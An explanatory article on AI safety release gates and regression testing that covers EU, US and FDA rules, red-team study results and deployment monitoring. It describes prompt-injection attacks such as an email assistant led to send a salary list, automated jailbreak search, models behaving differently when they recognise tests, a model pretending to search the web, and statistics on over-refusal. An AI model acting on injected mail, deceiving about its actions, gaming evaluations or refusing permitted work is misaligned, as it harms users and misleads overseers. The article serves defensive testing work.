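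Prompt injection will make that judgement difficult. Language models have no dependable defence against it, so on a strict reading, any assistant that reads outside mail has a known exploitable vulnerability. A more practical reading would consider the whole product, and the manufacturer could then argue that the salary-list attack is no longer exploitable if the assistant sends mail only to addresses the user has typed. It would be much harder to make that argument for an assistant that just resists the attack 99% of the time.

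After release, manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay. If attackers are exploiting a flaw, the manufacturer must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of it. These duties cover only security flaws, not harmful replies.

The AI Act covers more kinds of harm but is less definite about individual flaws. Article 9 requires the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be acceptable. Assessing the whole system should help when medium-severity findings combine into a serious attack. But Article 9 doesn't define "acceptable", so two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same finding. High-risk systems must also resist attacks. The Omnibus confirms that meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's.

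From 2 December 2026, European Union law prohibits companies from marketing an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the system has adequate safeguards. The ban also covers systems that aren't high-risk. The safeguards must reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the company must correct misuse that people report.

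An image generator's regression suite should therefore include reported ways around its filters. The recitals, which explain the law, allow safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, so the standard isn't necessarily zero failures, but they don't give an acceptable failure rate. Testing for child abuse material is legally sensitive because a successful attack produces illegal content. The recitals allow legitimate red teaming where national law provides a defence, so a company needs legal advice before it runs such a test.

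US law requires manufacturers of connected medical devices to be able to patch "critical" vulnerabilities as soon as possible if they could cause uncontrolled risks, and to fix other unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule. This duty to issue updates doesn't block every release with an open finding rated critical or high.

NIST's secure-development guidance has companies assess vulnerabilities and fix them in order of priority. Under its broader AI risk management framework, an organisation can reduce, avoid, transfer or accept a risk. The bug bar described earlier is therefore stricter than the official US guidance.

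### When does a change require a new assessment?

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

A provider often can't tell whether a change affects compliance until it tests the new version. A new language model might leave the applicant-ranking tool as fair as before or make it reject far more women. The Act doesn't mention regression tests, but running the regression suite on both versions would give the provider evidence either way.

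The European Commission's *Recital 128* calls for a new assessment when a change "may" affect compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. If changing the operating system can require reassessment, replacing the language model surely can too. But a recital only guides interpretation, and the definition of substantial modification refers to changes that do affect compliance. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

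Smaller changes also need some control. The European Commission's *Article 17* requires providers of high-risk systems to document procedures for managing modifications, and to specify which tests they will run before, during and after development, and how often. Zhou's schedule of tests triggered by different changes would be one way to do this.

A company that rents its model also needs to know when the model changes. The Omnibus requires suppliers of AI models used in high-risk systems to agree in writing what information, technical access and help they will give, so that the system's provider can comply. The product team could use this agreement to ask for notice of updates and continued access to the old version while it runs its tests. The law doesn't list either, so the team has to negotiate them.

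A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new rules apply has to comply only if it later changes the system's design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore benefit from launching in November 2027 and then avoiding major changes, which might include safety improvements. Whether a new model counts as a significant design change will matter a great deal to companies that update their models every few months.

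The Cyber Resilience Act likewise requires a manufacturer to reassess a product after a substantial modification. A security update that only reduces risk doesn't normally count as one. A new model that blocks one attack but also gives the assistant new abilities would be harder to describe as only reducing risk.

The FDA has the most developed approach to repeated updates. When a company applies to sell a medical device that contains AI, it can include a plan for future changes. The plan lists the changes, explains how the company will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

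Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners. The plan might require the retrained version to detect at least 92% of strokes in a stored test set. If it detects 90%, the company can't release it under the plan. Lowering the limit to 89% wouldn't help, because the FDA authorised the 92% limit. In this respect the plan is much closer to a strict release gate than the AI Act is, because the FDA has reviewed the criterion before the company knows the result.

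Article 43 of the AI Act similarly exempts changes that the provider planned in the original assessment of a system that keeps learning after release. The Act's definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes more generally. A provider might therefore argue that it had planned for new models by describing in advance how it would test them. Authorities would probably not accept a plan to install whatever model the supplier releases next, because nobody could have assessed that model's effects during the original assessment.

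The voluntary texts are simpler. The UK code treats a major update as a new version that needs new security testing, and encourages developers to let customers try model changes early and stay on dated versions. NIST's Generative AI Profile recommends reassessing risks after fine-tuning a model or connecting it to new documents. NIST's general framework for secure software, on which the AI guidance builds, recommends adding tests for previously reported vulnerabilities to prevent their return.

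## What can a passed regression suite not show?

Replaying stored attacks shows whether the old attacks still work. An attacker who develops new attacks against the new version may do much better. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, measured the difference on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of models with published weights. Attacks developed against the other three generations succeeded against Gemma 3 in 4.5% to 6.7% of cases, while attacks developed against Gemma 3 itself succeeded in 33.7%.

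### Old attacks on a new model

Mitra generated attacks with a program that starts with 400 harmful requests, alters them over 200 rounds and keeps the best-scoring version of each type. Mitra ran the program three times on each model, from different random starting points, and then sent each collection unchanged to the other three models. An attack counted as successful if a judge model labelled the answer harmful and not a refusal.

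The program could adjust its attacks to Gemma 3's answers, while the replayed attacks were fixed and had been developed for other models. A low success rate on replay therefore shows that Gemma 3 lacks most of the specific weaknesses of related models, but it is little evidence about Gemma 3's own. On replay alone, Gemma 3 would have looked about as safe as Gemma 1, where replayed attacks succeeded in 4.7% to 7.9% of cases, but it was the weakest of the four models against attacks developed for each one.

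Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test that finds nothing is evidence of safety only if it would probably have found something in an unsafe model. If a stored attack fails just as often against models with a new weakness as against models without it, its failure is no evidence of whether a model has that weakness.

The Gemma figures probably exaggerate the problem for a real suite. Mitra replayed whole collections, in which only 12% to 21% of attacks, on average, had worked on the model they were meant for. If all the successful replays came from those attacks, then between a fifth and a half of them also worked on Gemma 3. A regression suite stores attacks that have worked at least once, so its replay rate should be higher than Mitra's.

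The study is also small. With three runs per model, the results of two equally vulnerable generations would fail to overlap one time in ten by chance, so Mitra does not claim statistical significance. The judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model checked 46 answers that Llama had classified as harmful and gave the same verdict on 34 (74%). Even if a quarter of the successes against Gemma 3 were false, the success rate would still be about 25%.

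How a suite defines a successful attack matters more. An earlier version of the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, and by that standard 44% to 46% of the stored attacks worked on Gemma 3. The judge rated most of those answers harmless. A suite that passes only refusals could therefore raise many false alarms.

Replaying stored attacks can still expose many failures when the attacks are good. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public competition in attacking an email assistant. The researchers later ran the collected attacks unchanged against models not used in the competition. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 22% against GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. They also succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, whose attack success rate on existing tests was below 5%. A low success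 rate on replayed attacks is therefore only weak evidence that a model is secure, although a high rate is clearly a bad sign.

### Attacking each release afresh

The remedy is to run new red teaming on every candidate. *GPT-Red* (2026), on OpenAI's automated attacker, found that attacks developed against one model did not always work well against others, so red-team results from an earlier model are a poor substitute. In Mitra's study, each new search for attacks took about four hours on two graphics processors, which many companies could afford, though searching against a leading rented model would cost more.

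One search is not enough. Mitra's three searches against Gemma 2 had success rates from 9.7% to 30.6%, so a team that ran only the least successful one might have thought the model about three times safer than a team that ran only the most successful one. The team should also run the same search on the baseline. Otherwise a higher success rate could reflect a better attacker rather than a worse model, which is the problem with Franco's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

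A gate that tried each attack only once would also badly underestimate a persistent attacker's chance of success. The Decoder reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a strong prompt injection got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time with ten attempts, and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so the model seems to resist some attacks quite consistently.

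New attacks still cover only the harms that the testers thought of. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that automated attackers beat human ones on several benchmarks, finding more weaknesses faster and at lower cost. But each benchmark starts from a fixed list of harms, kinds of attack and settings, and a high score can't show that the list was right. For example, an automated attacker set up to extract the salary list will not detect that the assistant gives one customer's address to another.

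Outside testers help because they don't share all of the developers' assumptions and have less to gain from a launch. Anthropic's system card of May 2026, for example, covers an external red-teaming benchmark, tests with attackers who adapt, and a live bug bounty, in which Anthropic pays outsiders who find flaws. But outsiders can only test what the company lets them reach, so they will not find the salary-list attack if they never get an account that can send mail.

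### When the team tunes the assistant to its own tests

If the product team keeps editing the assistant's instructions until every stored test passes, some edits will work only for the exact wording of a test. The pass rate is then no longer a good measure of how the assistant handles other inputs.

Programmers who use AI to repair code have the same problem. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote repairs for 449 software problems. Of the 229 repairs that passed tests generated by another AI system, 50 (21.8%) failed withheld tests. With GPT-4o the share was 33.0%. Nobody had yet revised these repairs to pass the generated tests, so the generated tests missed this many failures even before any tuning.

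Passing a test also shows less when the system was tuned to pass it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses a further experiment from the same study, in which the system could see the genuine test for a bug while it worked. Some of the resulting repairs passed that test but failed the withheld regression tests. A test that guided a repair is no longer independent evidence that the repair was sound, but it should stay in the suite because it can still detect a later regression.

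In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten safety filters on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. The accuracy of the best filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that the filters' training data included the published prompts, but did not confirm it.

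The new prompts were also harder, since many presented a harmful request as research or ordinary business. The new set had a smaller share of harmless prompts, too. At least 500 of the published prompts were harmless, so a filter that let everything through would have scored at least 38% on that set but only 7% on the new one. Memorised prompts may explain some of the fall, but nobody can tell how much. Another filter, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, lost only 6.5 points, so a steep fall isn't inevitable.

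The hidden variants recommended earlier are the main remedy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) applies the same idea to a shared industry test, describing its attacks only in general terms so that developers can't prepare for them. Hidden tests will catch a fix that only recognises one email, but they are less likely to catch a blind spot shared by the person who wrote the tests and the person who wrote the fix. They also become less effective over time, and MLCommons warns that some of its older attacks may be weaker against newer models.

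When a company rents its model, the provider's servers receive every hidden test the team runs. The team should check whether its contract lets the provider train on those tests.

### Tests and real use

A result from one environment can also fail to hold in another. According to VentureBeat, prompt injection never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With the safeguards on, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

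*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that handwritten attacks on a web-browsing agent failed all 140 times, while attacks on coding agents using the same model weights succeeded up to 100% of the time. The coding attacks used text found by an automated search, so the difference isn't due to the setting alone. Still, a team that moves its assistant from the browser to a coding tool can't assume the old result applies.

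Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which the size and direction of the change varied between models.

The most direct evidence on stored failures comes from an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It compares two ways of forecasting how a new model will behave with real users. The first uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which is close to a regression suite. The second takes ordinary ChatGPT conversations with an older model, keeps everything up to a user's latest message, and has the new model write the next reply.

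They then looked at 13 cases in which a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. The stored failures predicted the direction of the change in seven cases, about what chance would give, while the ordinary conversations predicted it in 12. The sample is small, and the researchers were testing their own method. But the result makes sense, because a prompt chosen because it once caused a failure is not typical of what users ask. The email assistant could pass every salary-list test and still start inventing deadlines more often.

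A product team can copy this method by replaying past requests from users who have consented. The simulated conversations also look real. When GPT-5.2 had to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of the simulated conversations, similar to the rate for real ones.

But the forecasts can be badly wrong. The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute this to differences between their simulation and the live product. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. The method will also usually miss very rare failures, since a million conversations are unlikely to contain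 one that happens once in ten million. Testing an assistant that uses tools also requires a convincing copy of the mailbox and files, because an untested version must not send real emails.

Some failures will appear only after release, which is the reason to release in stages and monitor the results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it rated the ones they missed as low-severity. It published no counts, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvement was.

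A staged rollout works best for failures that are frequent and easy to notice. Suppose the assistant leaks a document once in 100,000 requests, and the first 1% of customers make 10,000 requests in a week. There is a 90% chance that no leak happens that week. Users may also like the fault, as they did in the limited trial of the GPT-4o update. In the salary list example, the monitor has to block the message before it is sent, because an alert a minute later would be too late.

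### Do stricter gates make assistants refuse too much?

If a gate counts only harmful answers, refusing more requests is an easy way to pass it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 models with published weights. These are some of their results on a set of prompts built to test unnecessary refusals:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
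|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two rates were almost uncorrelated across all 21 models (−0.03). Airavata did badly on both, but Qwen did well on both, so a model can be safe without refusing everything that sounds dangerous.

But this compares different models, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model stricter. That sometimes does make the model refuse more harmless prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) includes a defence that cut the attack success rate to 5.46% but refused 76% of harmless prompts. Those prompts came from tests of over-refusal, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer refusals.

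Commercial models show smaller changes in both directions. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Opus 4.5 handled 99.78% of harmful requests safely and refused 0.23% of harmless ones, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. But in July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 kept its high safety scores on single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

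None of these studies compared the same product with and without a release gate, so they can't show that gates cause over-refusal. They do show that a single update can both reduce harmful answers and make the model less useful. Safeguards outside the model can also make a product less useful. OpenAI deliberately made its new monitor cautious at first and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less.

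The remedy is a separate limit in the gate for unnecessary refusals, measured on the harmless look-alikes already in the suite. But detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.23% takes roughly 7,400 harmless prompts per version, by the earlier formula for comparing two versions. Most product teams will have to rely on complaints and usage records to detect changes that small.

### What replay does establish

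Rerunning a regression test gives good evidence about the failure the test was made from. Kaur recommends trying any attack on a model known to have the weakness, because otherwise nobody knows how much it means when the attack fails. For a regression test, the team has already done this check by running it on the unfixed version.

As explained earlier, ten clean runs are enough to rule out a full return of the salary-list flaw, but they are weak evidence against a partial return. Ten clean runs are only about 1.5 times as likely if the fix still holds the attack's success rate to 1% as they are if the rate has risen to 5%.

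A larger suite can support a broader claim if the failures in question are fairly common. Kaur considers 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test. If none produces a harmful answer, the odds that the true failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The same result raises the odds of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

Runs of similar prompts provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. If a team runs 12 wordings of an attack 25 times each, and the results within each wording are slightly correlated (0.1), Kaur's correction reduces the 300 runs to the equivalent of about 88 independent ones. Writing more wordings and running each one fewer times gives a better test for the same money.

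Replay also takes little time and effort. In Mitra's study, sending a stored collection to another model took about eight minutes, compared with about four hours for a new search. The team has already written the pass condition and prepared the fake salary list, so replay mostly requires computer time.

A company can reasonably say that it didn't foresee a completely new attack, but it has much less of an excuse when a known one works again, because it had already confirmed the failure, fixed it and kept a test that would probably have caught it. An attacker who saved the original email can also easily try it on every new version. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities applies, a manufacturer will find it hard to argue that it didn't know about a flaw that its own regression suite tests for.
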